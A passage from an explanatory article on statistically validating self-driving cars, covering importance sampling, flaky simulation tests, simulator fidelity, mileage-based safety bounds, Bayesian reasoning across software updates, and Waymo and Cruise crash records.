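√((1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10%, n has to be about 10⁸. An ordinary QuantiVA run took 2.34 minutes, so one simulator would take about 445 years to complete that many runs.

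Importance sampling makes failures more common in the tests and corrects for this afterwards. The engineers draw scenarios from a sampler, a program that generates dangerous scenarios more often than the road does. Each run then gets a weight:

weight = probability on the road ÷ probability under the sampler

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

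Suppose the sampler makes the car fail in 10% of runs and every failure has the same weight. The weight must be 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. In 900 runs, about 90 fail, so the estimate is 90 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 900 = 10⁻⁶, which is correct. The relative error is √(0.9 ÷ (900 × 0.1)), which is again 10%. The same simulator would finish these runs in about 35 hours.

Weights are ideally equal, but a poorly chosen sampler can make them very unequal. In Corso and Kochenderfer's left-turn scenario, the oncoming driver does nothing unusual in a given time step with a probability of 0.976, and brakes hard with a probability of 0.001. Their comparison sampler gave all seven options, including "nothing unusual", equal probability. In a hypothetical crash, the driver brakes hard in 2 of 20 steps and does nothing unusual in the other 18. The probability of this exact sequence is about 6.5 in 10 million under the traffic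 model, but about 1 in 80 quadrillion under the sampler. Its weight, the ratio of the two probabilities, would be about 50 billion. The sampler could produce many crashes in which the driver brakes, accelerates and signals almost constantly, but it would almost never produce this one, which is much more likely under the traffic model.

Better samplers use the results of earlier runs to focus on scenarios where failure is more likely. In the cross-entropy method, which Corso and colleagues describe, engineers start with a sampler that generates scenarios close to ordinary traffic, keep the runs that came nearest to failure, adjust the sampler to make similar runs more common, and repeat.

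Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into more likely steps. Suppose one simulated run in ten brings the car within 3 metres of a pedestrian, and one in ten of those brings it within 2 metres. If there are six such levels and the last is a collision, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. Each factor of 0.1 is easy to estimate. At every level, the program copies the most dangerous runs and makes small random changes to them to find runs that reach the next level.

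### When the car changes but the sampler doesn't

A sampler built for one version of the car concentrates on that version's failures. The following invented example shows what can happen when developers retune the car but keep the same sampler.

Suppose the old version hits pedestrians only when they emerge from behind a parked van, in a set of situations with a total probability of 1 in a million. The sampler draws 10% of its runs from those situations and 90% from ordinary traffic. After the developers retune the planner, the car fails in only a tenth of the van situations, but it also hits some pedestrians who turn back halfway across.

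| Failures per million encounters (invented) | Old version | Retuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian emerges from behind a van | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian turns back | 0 | 2.0 |
| True total | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Typical estimate from 900 runs | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In the tests, the car appears to have become ten times safer, but it has actually become about twice as dangerous. About nine of the 900 runs end in a collision, all involving the van. An engineer who calculates the relative error from those runs gets about 33%, and can't tell from the results that the estimate is 21 times too low.

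The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over endlessly many such test campaigns would be correct. In about 1 campaign in 600, a pedestrian who turns back would cause a collision in one of the ordinary-traffic runs. That collision would have a weight of about 1.1, compared with 0.00001 for the others, and would raise the estimate to nearly 600 times the true rate. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 50 million runs, slightly more than plain sampling needs. If the sampler never generated pedestrians who turn back, no number of runs would correct the estimate.

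Developers can rebuild the sampler for each version, but they first have to find the new failures, which is the problem the sampler was meant to solve. For learned systems, Corso and colleagues describe collecting failures from earlier, weaker versions, where they are easier to find, and using them to build a sampler for the final version. This works if the final version fails in related ways. That assumption is reasonable for a network improving during one training run, but less so after retraining from scratch, since D'Amour and colleagues found that copies with equal scores can make different errors.

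### Training traffic to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied importance sampling to whole drives through traffic. The simulated vehicles normally follow a model of human driving based on recorded traffic. When a crash becomes possible within a short time, such as one second, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous move.

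For example, suppose a human driver would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at that moment, and the network raises this to 1 in 10. If the vehicle cuts in, the program multiplies the run's weight by 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. If it doesn't, the program multiplies the weight by 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. Because the network changes the probabilities at only a few moments, the weights vary much less than they would if it changed them at every step.

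The network is hard to train because most of a drive provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense". For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the steps.

The table compares the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimated crash rate.

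| Test | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

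The first row can be checked against the crash rates. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million drives, and at that rate the sampling formula gives 190 million tests for the required precision. With the trained traffic, it crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 drives, and about 9,300 tests would have been enough if every crash had the same weight. The method needed about ten times as many, so the weights still varied considerably.

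A sampler that produces more crashes isn't necessarily better. Feng and colleagues also tried a training method in which the network learned from traffic it was controlling. The crash rate rose during training, but the resulting sampler underestimated the car's true crash rate.

The "true" rate here is the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. The comparison shows that the method reproduces the slow simulation's result much faster, but it doesn't show whether that result matches the crash rate on real roads. The tests varied road layout and the movement of other vehicles, but not the weather. The track tests used a real car surrounded by virtual vehicles, so they couldn't show whether its sensors would have detected real ones.

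The same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model, again about 1,000 times faster than plain sampling. Developers may therefore be able to keep a sampler after retuning without the loss of accuracy seen in the van example. But the sampler could still be inaccurate for the next release, which may have a weakness that neither model had.

### Which crashes count against the car

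A sampler can also cause crashes that no driver could avoid. If a simulated vehicle swerves into the car from a metre away, the collision reveals little about the car's driving. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained adversarial traffic to cause avoidable collisions. Their method, CARS, counts a collision against the car under test only if a "careful and competent driver" would have avoided it. The term comes from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, and researchers have turned it into formulas for how soon and how hard such a driver would brake.

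In tests based on recorded urban traffic, the main reference driver would have avoided 88.7% of the method's collisions, about twice the share for the best competing method. The figure depends on the choice of reference. A Japanese model of a careful driver would have avoided 79.7%, and a model based on formal safe distances would have avoided 97.1%. All three would have avoided the same 73.8%. Without retraining, the method's share under the main reference fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues attribute the roundabout result partly to the curved paths, where the reference driver has fewer ways to avoid a collision by braking.

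The share stayed high with two other planners under test, at 87.8% for one similar to the original and 86.0% for one with a different design. These percentages measure the quality of the crashes that CARS finds, not how often the planners crash or whether CARS found every kind of crash a new planner can have.

The reference drivers differ mainly in reaction time and braking, so they can't show whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. Waymo's calculation for the Santa Monica collision has the same limitation. Filtering out "unavoidable" crashes could therefore remove some that better anticipation would have prevented. A risk norm counts crashes regardless of blame, so those crashes have to stay in the total.

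### Testing functions separately

Developers can also reduce the number of simulation runs by testing perception, prediction, planning and control separately. Planner tests, for example, can leave out the position of the sun, which affects whether a camera detects a pedestrian but not what the planner does with a given list of objects. One set of perception tests can also serve several similar scenario types.

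For nine motorway scenarios, separate testing would reduce the number of tests by a factor of about 20 to 130. The calculation extends the method of covering every pair of settings to larger groups of variables. Covering every combination of three variables would take 6.8 million tests of the whole system, or 50,000 with separate testing. For combinations of ten variables, it would take 670 trillion tests of the whole system, or 31 trillion with separate testing. At a thousand simulated tests a second, 31 trillion would still take nearly 1,000 years.

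The factor depends on several untested assumptions. The ranges and step sizes for the variables come from expert judgement. The choice of three to ten variables is based on failures in other kinds of software, where no failure needed more than six conditions at once. The calculation also assumes that failures within one function need fewer coinciding conditions than failures of the whole system. Nobody had the data on automated driving to check this.

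Separate tests can also miss failures caused by interactions between functions. In the earlier example of the corrected distance error, the improved perception module and the unchanged planner could each have passed their own tests, even though together they hit the pedestrian. An end-to-end network may have no clear boundary at which to test perception and planning separately.

Corso and colleagues describe a way to combine system tests with detailed tests of a learned component, such as a detector. Engineers first replace the detector with a simple stand-in and run the system twice, once with the stand-in working perfectly and once with it working badly. They then concentrate the detector tests on situations where the car is safe in the first run but not in the second.

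The earlier pedestrian requirement gives a rough example. A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 14.5 metres to stop if its detector reports a pedestrian within 0.2 seconds, and about 26 metres if a hypothetical slower detector takes a second longer. When a pedestrian steps out between those distances, the choice of detector determines whether the car stops in time. At shorter distances the car can't stop even with the faster detector, though the planner could have approached more slowly, and at longer distances either detector is fast enough. The perception team can use this range to identify the images that matter most for safety, but the range changes when someone retunes the planner.

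### When the same test gives different results

The methods so far are easiest to use if a scenario gives the same result every time it is run. Adaptive stress testing, as Koren and colleagues set it up, returns to a promising situation by replaying the same actions from the start. If the replay goes differently, the search may be building on a situation that the replay did not reproduce. In practice, simulated tests can be what software engineers call flaky, passing on one run and failing on the next.

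Timing is one cause, because parts of a driving system run at the same time and exchange messages. A busy computer may deliver a detection just too late for the planner's next update. In the invented braking example, one extra frame turned a stop just short of the child into a collision, and a delay of a tenth of a second in the simulator could do the same.

Many driving simulators use game engines, which are designed for smooth motion on screen rather than exactly repeatable calculations. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in CARLA between tests with the same initial conditions and sequence of events. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as possible causes. Randomly generated traffic adds variation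 unless engineers fix the random seed.

The driving system can also make test results hard to reproduce. Even if its planner gives the same output for the same input, as the planners in Apollo and Autoware do, the car may behave differently because the input arrives at a different moment. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) found that many of Apollo's failures in a simulator called SVL were not completely reproducible, and named Apollo as a main reason. The simulator also became slower and less responsive over a long series of tests, so a failure late in the series might come from the computer's workload rather than the scenario.

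Estimates of how many tests are flaky differ widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% were flaky, depending on the definition of a failed test. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025) and *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to the summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, also found that flakiness was common across two simulators and five test setups.

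Part of the difference may come from the number of repeats. A test that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten times in a row, so an experiment with ten repeats would usually classify it as stable.

The 2022 experiment excluded its flaky tests. This makes a dataset cleaner but can remove the most informative cases. A small change in timing reverses the result only when the car is close to the boundary between stopping and hitting someone, which is where safety engineers most want to test.

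Alternatively, engineers can report a failure rate instead of a pass or fail. If a car hits the pedestrian in 3 of 20 repeats, the estimated failure rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. If it passes all 20, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

Failure rates matter most when developers compare versions. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each fail 10% of the time, and a developer runs each one once before and once after a change that has no effect. About 90 scenarios will look fixed and another 90 will look broken. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to identify flaky tests from a small number of runs, which would reduce the number of repeat runs needed.

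Running 20,000 different scenarios once each usually gives a better estimate of the average failure rate over the whole ODD than running 1,000 scenarios 20 times each, and takes about the same computing time. Repeats are necessary when a claim is about one particular scenario, such as a crash that a developer says it has fixed.

Importance sampling can also account for results that vary between runs of the same scenario. If a scenario fails only 1% of the time, a sampler designed for repeatable results would boost it a hundredth as much as a scenario that always fails. According to Corso and colleagues, the best sampler for random results boosts scenarios in proportion to the square root of their failure rate, so it would boost this scenario a tenth as much. It runs such scenarios more often because each run is less likely to reveal the failure.

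Engineers can remove much of the variation between simulation runs by fixing the random seeds and making the simulator wait for every component before it advances the clock. This makes bugs easier to reproduce. But message timing also varies in a real car, and a perfectly repeatable simulator may test only one of the timings that occur on the road. To estimate a failure rate, it is better to vary the timing deliberately, using delays measured in the car, and to keep unrelated delays in the test computer from affecting the result.

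### Checking the simulator against the road

A simulator that gives the same result on every run can still be wrong. To check its accuracy, engineers can drive a real car through a scenario on a test track and reproduce the scenario in the simulator. They need to compare sensor data, detections and the car's path as well as the outcome, because two errors can cancel out. For example, simulated pedestrians may be too easy to detect while simulated brakes are too weak.

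Simulated images are a particular problem for learned components because they can look realistic to a person and still affect a network differently from real ones. The physical fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues first tried had this problem. *Bridging the Gap between Real world and Synthetic Images* (2024) points out that a network trained on real images may get misleadingly low scores on simulated ones. Developers can use another network to make simulated images look more like real ones, but this may affect the tests in unpredictable ways. For example, if that network makes a faint pedestrian clearer, the detector being tested passes a test that it should have failed.

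Running the same tests on a second simulator provides a partial check on the first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) does this and prioritizes tests with the same outcome on both, on the grounds that these are less likely to be flaky. This can filter out failures caused by one simulator's quirks. Agreement is weaker evidence of realism, since both simulators may have the same flaw, such as pedestrians who never react to the car.

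Learned world models make this check more important. A world model is a network trained on recorded driving to predict what will happen, and sometimes what the cameras will show, if the car takes a given action. It can produce streets and behaviour that nobody programmed. But it is also a tuned system with weights that nobody can inspect, and it has the least data for rare events such as crashes. If developers train the world model and the driving system on the same recordings, the simulated tests may omit the same kinds of pedestrian that the driving system never saw in training. Developers also need to repeat the check when they retrain the world model, even if the car is unchanged.

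Comparing simulated encounters with real ones can't establish the accuracy needed for very low failure rates. Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the simulated car avoids a pedestrian whom the real car would hit. A simulated failure rate of 1 in a million would then be about 100 times too low. To show with 95% confidence that such disagreements occur less than once per million encounters, engineers would need about 3 million matched real encounters with no disagreements. With that many real encounters, they could estimate the car's failure rate directly. For the rarest crashes, they have to assume that a simulator accurate in conditions they can stage or record is also accurate in conditions they can't.

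## Using road driving as statistical evidence

On a public road, the pedestrians, the weather and the delays inside the car are all real, so nobody has to prove that a simulator is accurate. But the worst outcomes are rare. In the United States in 2013, there was about one road death per 92 million miles of human driving. A test fleet can therefore drive for years and provide very little evidence about its own fatality rate.

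### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, p never changes, and one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, engineers need enough miles that a car with a rate of p or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

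e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a target of 1 fatal crash in 100 million miles, n is about 300 million miles.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the car meets the target. The test also rejects many cars that meet the target. A car that exactly meets it has a 95% chance of at least one fatal crash in 300 million miles. For a car three times safer than the target the chance is 63%, and for one ten times safer it is 26%. The same claim can still be made after a fatal crash, but it takes more miles, about 474 million in total with one fatal crash, 630 million with two and 775 million with three.

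Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for deaths, injuries and crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a widely cited report from the research organisation RAND, using American human drivers as the benchmark. They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. The last calculation assumes that the fleet really is 20% better and requires the test to have an 80% chance of detecting this.

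| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

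A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need between 12.5 and about 500 years to drive the distances in the first column. If the improvement were 5% instead of 20%, the required distance would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

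Waymo's 200 million driverless miles exceed every distance in the injury and crash columns, but they are well short of the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a human-like fatality rate to within 20%.

Even these figures are optimistic, as Kalra and Paddock explain, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known. People don't report every crash, and the true injury rate may be nearer 103 per 100 million miles than 77. The human fatality rate also fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, partly because cars protected people better. If a fleet takes a decade to beat a human benchmark, the human rate may have changed by then.

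### An older argument about software

Some systems need to be so reliable that demonstrating it through failure-free testing would take infeasibly long, so confidence in them must also come from other sources. This is the main conclusion of Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as summarised by Zhao, Salako and colleagues in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

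The problem is easiest to see as a prediction. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t miles without a failure, the chance of getting through another s miles is

t ÷ (t + s)

If s equals t, the chance is 50%, so an assessor who has watched 300 million clean miles, and knows nothing else, should give even odds that the next 300 million will be clean. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so any test before release is tiny compared with the use it is meant to justify. Strigini (2021), in lecture slides, likewise argues that operational testing of cars alone can't give confidence over a much longer future. An assessor also has to count what was known before the driving began, and "even then, it may be very hard".

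The formula is kinder to short predictions. After 300 million clean miles, the chance of another 24 million is 93%.

### A fleet that changes every six weeks

All of these calculations assume that the system doesn't change, but developers keep retraining and retuning a learned driving system, often in response to what they learn from the test fleet.

A hypothetical fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release, meaning one fixed version of the software and all its parameters, every six weeks. Each release accumulates 24 million miles before the next one replaces it, which is 8% of the 300 million miles needed for a target of 1 fatal crash in 100 million miles. The fleet would have to drive 50 million miles a week to reach 300 million in six weeks.

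With no fatal crash in 24 million miles, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is one per 8 million miles, 12.5 times the target. The table shows that a dangerous release could easily complete its six weeks without a fatal crash.

| True rate of the release (invented) | Fatal crashes expected in 24 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| On target, 1 in 100 million miles | 0.24 | 79% |
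| Twice the target | 0.48 | 62% |
| Five times the target | 1.2 | 30% |
| Ten times the target | 2.4 | 9% |

The developer could count injuries instead. At the human rate, 24 million miles would produce about 18 reported injuries, so six weeks of driving is enough to show that a release causes far fewer injuries than human drivers. Detecting that a release is worse than the last one is harder. Suppose the old release injures 15 people per 100 million miles and the new one injures 30 (both figures are invented). The developer expects 3.6 injuries in six weeks at the old rate and sets an alarm at 8, which gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. With the injury rate doubled, the alarm would go off only 43% of the time.

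Developers have often used disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver takes over, as evidence because they are far more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in disengagements is useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for supporting safety claims. A team can lower the count by driving on easier roads, and the rare situations that cause deaths may not be the ones that make a safety driver take over.

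### Does each update restart the count?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that testing has to start again if even one line of the planning software changes, because the change may have introduced a new failure. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems. The paper puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and argues that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, so each change would require another 30 billion miles of testing.

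A distance of 30 billion miles is on the low side, because a car whose fatal accident rate is just above the acceptable limit has a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is acceptable would take about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident.

The argument depends on a difference between sensing and planning. A new detector can process old recordings, because the pedestrian in a recording looks nearly the same whichever detector is running. A new planner moves the car differently, and other road users respond to that movement, so old recordings don't show what would have happened. By this reasoning, an update to the detector alone wouldn't restart the count. This exception is hard to apply to an end-to-end network, because one round of training can change both what the network detects and how the car drives.

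"A single line of code" also covers very different changes. An engineer may be able to prove that an edit to a log message can't affect the brakes, in which case the miles driven before the edit still count as evidence. Nobody can prove this kind of thing for a retrained network, where every weight may have changed. For machine learning, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise calls it "likely to be infeasible" to support a reliability claim with data from earlier versions, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what has carried over.

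Mobileye had its own product to promote, and the paper proposes formal rules for safe distances in place of counting miles. That commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the proposed rules, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. The weak point of the arithmetic is the assumption that an assessor knows nothing about a new release except its own mileage.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

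Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues have studied that assumption for years. In their Bayesian approach, the assessor states a degree of belief about the failure rate before the test (the prior) and updates it with the results. The usual objection is that nobody can justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible rate, and that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior when a test has few or no failures.

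In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies much less than a full prior. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the car has met an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any car, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The result is the lowest final confidence that any of them gives.

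With no fatalities, the worst case is easy to describe. It puts probability θ on the car exactly meeting the goal and the rest on a car only just worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out, since such a car is the hardest bad one to detect. Solving for the miles needed to reach a final confidence c gives

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ) ] ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal, ε, a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The RAND method requires 275 million miles, and an assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

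Those 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%. An assessor who was 95% confident at the start would need no miles. The two methods require the same distance when θ is about 49%, so the Bayesian one saves driving only for an assessor who already sees at least a roughly even chance that the car is a hundred times safer than a human.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and doesn't use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. Simulation and experience with similar systems could add to that confidence. The subsystem is a reasonable source for a prior, provided it catches the learned component's mistakes. The method also discourages wishful thinking, because no amount of clean driving can support a claim better than the engineering goal, and fatalities greatly increase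 the mileage required. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles and the classical one requires 5 billion.

### Carrying miles across an update

To handle an update, Zhao and colleagues add another belief, a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. They again search for the worst prior that fits these beliefs. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the 95% claim above, and they ask how far the new version must drive to support the same claim.

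| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

So the mile count doesn't have to restart, but a 1% doubt about the update adds almost as many miles as the invented fleet drives in six weeks. With only 80% confidence that the update is no worse, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. It arises because the old version started with 90% confidence that it met the engineering goal, and the new version inherits that confidence only through the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old one.

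At 80% confidence, a longer clean record for the old version eventually weakens the case for the new one. An extraordinarily good record could mean that the old version was exceptionally safe and the update made it worse. The method has to account for that possibility, and only driving the new version can rule it out.

The argument therefore depends on φ, and 99% is hard to justify for a retrained network. To show from its update history, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 update in 100 makes the car worse, a developer would need about 300 updates in a row that didn't, which would take more than 34 years at one every six weeks. It would also have to know that each update was harmless, and six weeks of driving can't establish that. The confidence would have to come mainly from tests of the new release itself. Small doubts also add up over successive updates. If each update independently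 has a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that twelve in a row do none is 89%.

Related papers vary the form of the belief. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) covers software replaced by a version thought to be better. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to claims such as "proven in use". In all of this work, the assessor can count evidence from the old system only by stating how that system relates to the new one.

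Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, use a more conventional prior, which is easy to interpret as imaginary driving. The assessor chooses an expected event rate and a variance, which together translate into a number of events over a number of miles. An expected rate of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, with a variance of 0.1 in the same units, is equivalent to having already seen 2.5 deaths in 500 million miles. With that prior, a new variant would need only about 54 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 death per 100 million miles. A regulator can then ask the developer whether experience with an earlier variant should count as much as 500 million miles driven by the new one.

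Morton and colleagues found that such a prior can also increase the driving required. This happens when the earlier experience suggests a rate close to the limit and is only moderately reliable. In their examples, it also happens whenever the earlier rate was above the limit. They also let the system improve between rounds of testing. The expected improvement can make it worthwhile for a manufacturer to keep testing after a poor start, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed for release.

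Staged deployment uses the fact that short predictions are easier than long ones. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes letting a new system operate on a small scale at first and extending its use as safe operation accumulates, so that the risk at each stage stays acceptable. This limits how many people a bad release can hurt before someone notices. But the first stage has no driving record, so confidence in its safety depends entirely on other evidence, and the same is true after every update. Without that evidence, the first stage tests the release's safety on the road users around the cars.

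### When miles resemble each other

Both the zero-failure bound and the Bayesian methods described so far assume that what happens in one mile is independent of what happens in the others. But a robotaxi fleet drives the same streets repeatedly, and all its cars run the same network, so a flaw in the network can stay hidden for a long time and then cause several crashes in one week.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to allow for doubt that the tests are independent. As a failure-free record grows, confidence in the claimed rate rises at first but eventually falls, because a very long run without a failure starts to look like evidence that the tests all resemble each other and so provide less evidence than their number suggests. 500 million clean miles in one dry city district may therefore deserve less weight than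 the formula 3 ÷ p gives them. If the record contains a few failures, confidence can continue rising towards certainty, although more failures, or failures one after another, require more testing.

The level of detail in driving records also affects what assessors can conclude from them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. In their synthetic example, it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A log that records only "four errors" does not distinguish needless braking from a failure to brake for a child. They show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data even when they try to use it cautiously.

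Sorting the errors is difficult even with a full log. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the log doesn't show what the car would have done otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it in simulation. The same applies when a safety driver takes over during a road test.

### Crash rates from driverless fleets

The first comparisons with human drivers covered too few miles to be conclusive. Google's fleet, later Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and was involved in 11 crashes. According to Kalra and Paddock, researchers found that the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

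By 2025, Waymo's researchers had far more data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) covers crashes up to January of that year in cars with no human driver. It compares the crash rates of these cars, at several levels of severity, with human crash rates for the same areas, calculated from police reports and mileage data. Crashes causing a suspected serious injury or death were 85% less common than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. Among crashes with any reported injury, those involving pedestrians were 92% less common and those involving cyclists 82% less common.

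The interval for serious-injury crashes is wide because there were so few of them. Its lower end would still be a large improvement on human drivers, and its upper end would mean the cars had almost eliminated such crashes.

Insurance claims provide a partial check, since they don't depend on how the police record injuries. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human-driven cars. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The bodily injury figure is based on two claims. Liability claims also depend on who was to blame, so the data may leave out crashes that a more cautious driver could have avoided.

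Waymo was involved in both studies, and neither resolves Kalra and Paddock's concerns about the benchmark. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes the human crash rate look too low and biases the comparison against Waymo. But the human average also includes old cars and drunk drivers, which makes it easier to beat. Underreporting affects the serious-injury results less, but they are based on the fewest events. Outsiders can repeat such a comparison only if the operator publishes both its driverless mileage and its crashes.

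A driving system can have a favourable average collision rate and still behave dangerously in rare situations. In 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, published a comparison from its first million driverless miles in which its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. That October, another car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. The million miles gave some evidence about ordinary collisions but were unlikely to reveal how the software would behave with a person trapped under the car.

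### From a pooled record to the next release

A fleet study combines miles from many releases. In a year and a half, the hypothetical fleet uses 13 releases and covers 312 million miles. If it has no fatal crashes, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that its average rate over that period was below 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles, even though the releases differed.

The average is a fair measure of what the public experienced, and it is also some evidence about the developer. A company whose releases have injured far fewer people than human drivers, over many cities and many updates, is probably doing something right in training, testing and deciding what to release. This is a reason to expect the next release to be good too, if the company makes it the same way.

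The clean record is weaker evidence about any single release. It is compatible with one of the 13 releases having had a fatal crash rate of nearly 1 in 8 million miles, provided the others were close to perfect. Even if an assessor knew that all 13 had been safe and treated them as independent draws from the same process, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 21% of releases from that process are unsafe. A new sensor, a larger network or a move onto motorways would weaken that conclusion, because the next release would no longer come from the same process.

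The evidence is weakest for deaths. At the human rate, about two deaths would occur in 200 million miles. Even if a fleet had driven that far without a death, the zero-failure upper bound on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human average of 1.09.

Injury rates may be a poor guide to death rates for a learned driver, because it may crash in different ways from a human. Among human drivers, injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, but a fleet's ratio could be much lower. Suppose, as an invented case, that a fleet avoids nearly all low-speed collisions and injures or kills 15 people per 100 million miles, against 77 reported injuries for human drivers. If the remaining crashes happen because a detector misses some pedestrians completely, so that the car hits them without braking, one victim in ten might die. The fleet would then kill 1.5 people per 100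 million miles, compared with about 1.1 for human drivers, even though its injury rate was about a fifth of theirs.

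## Limiting the learned component while the vehicle drives

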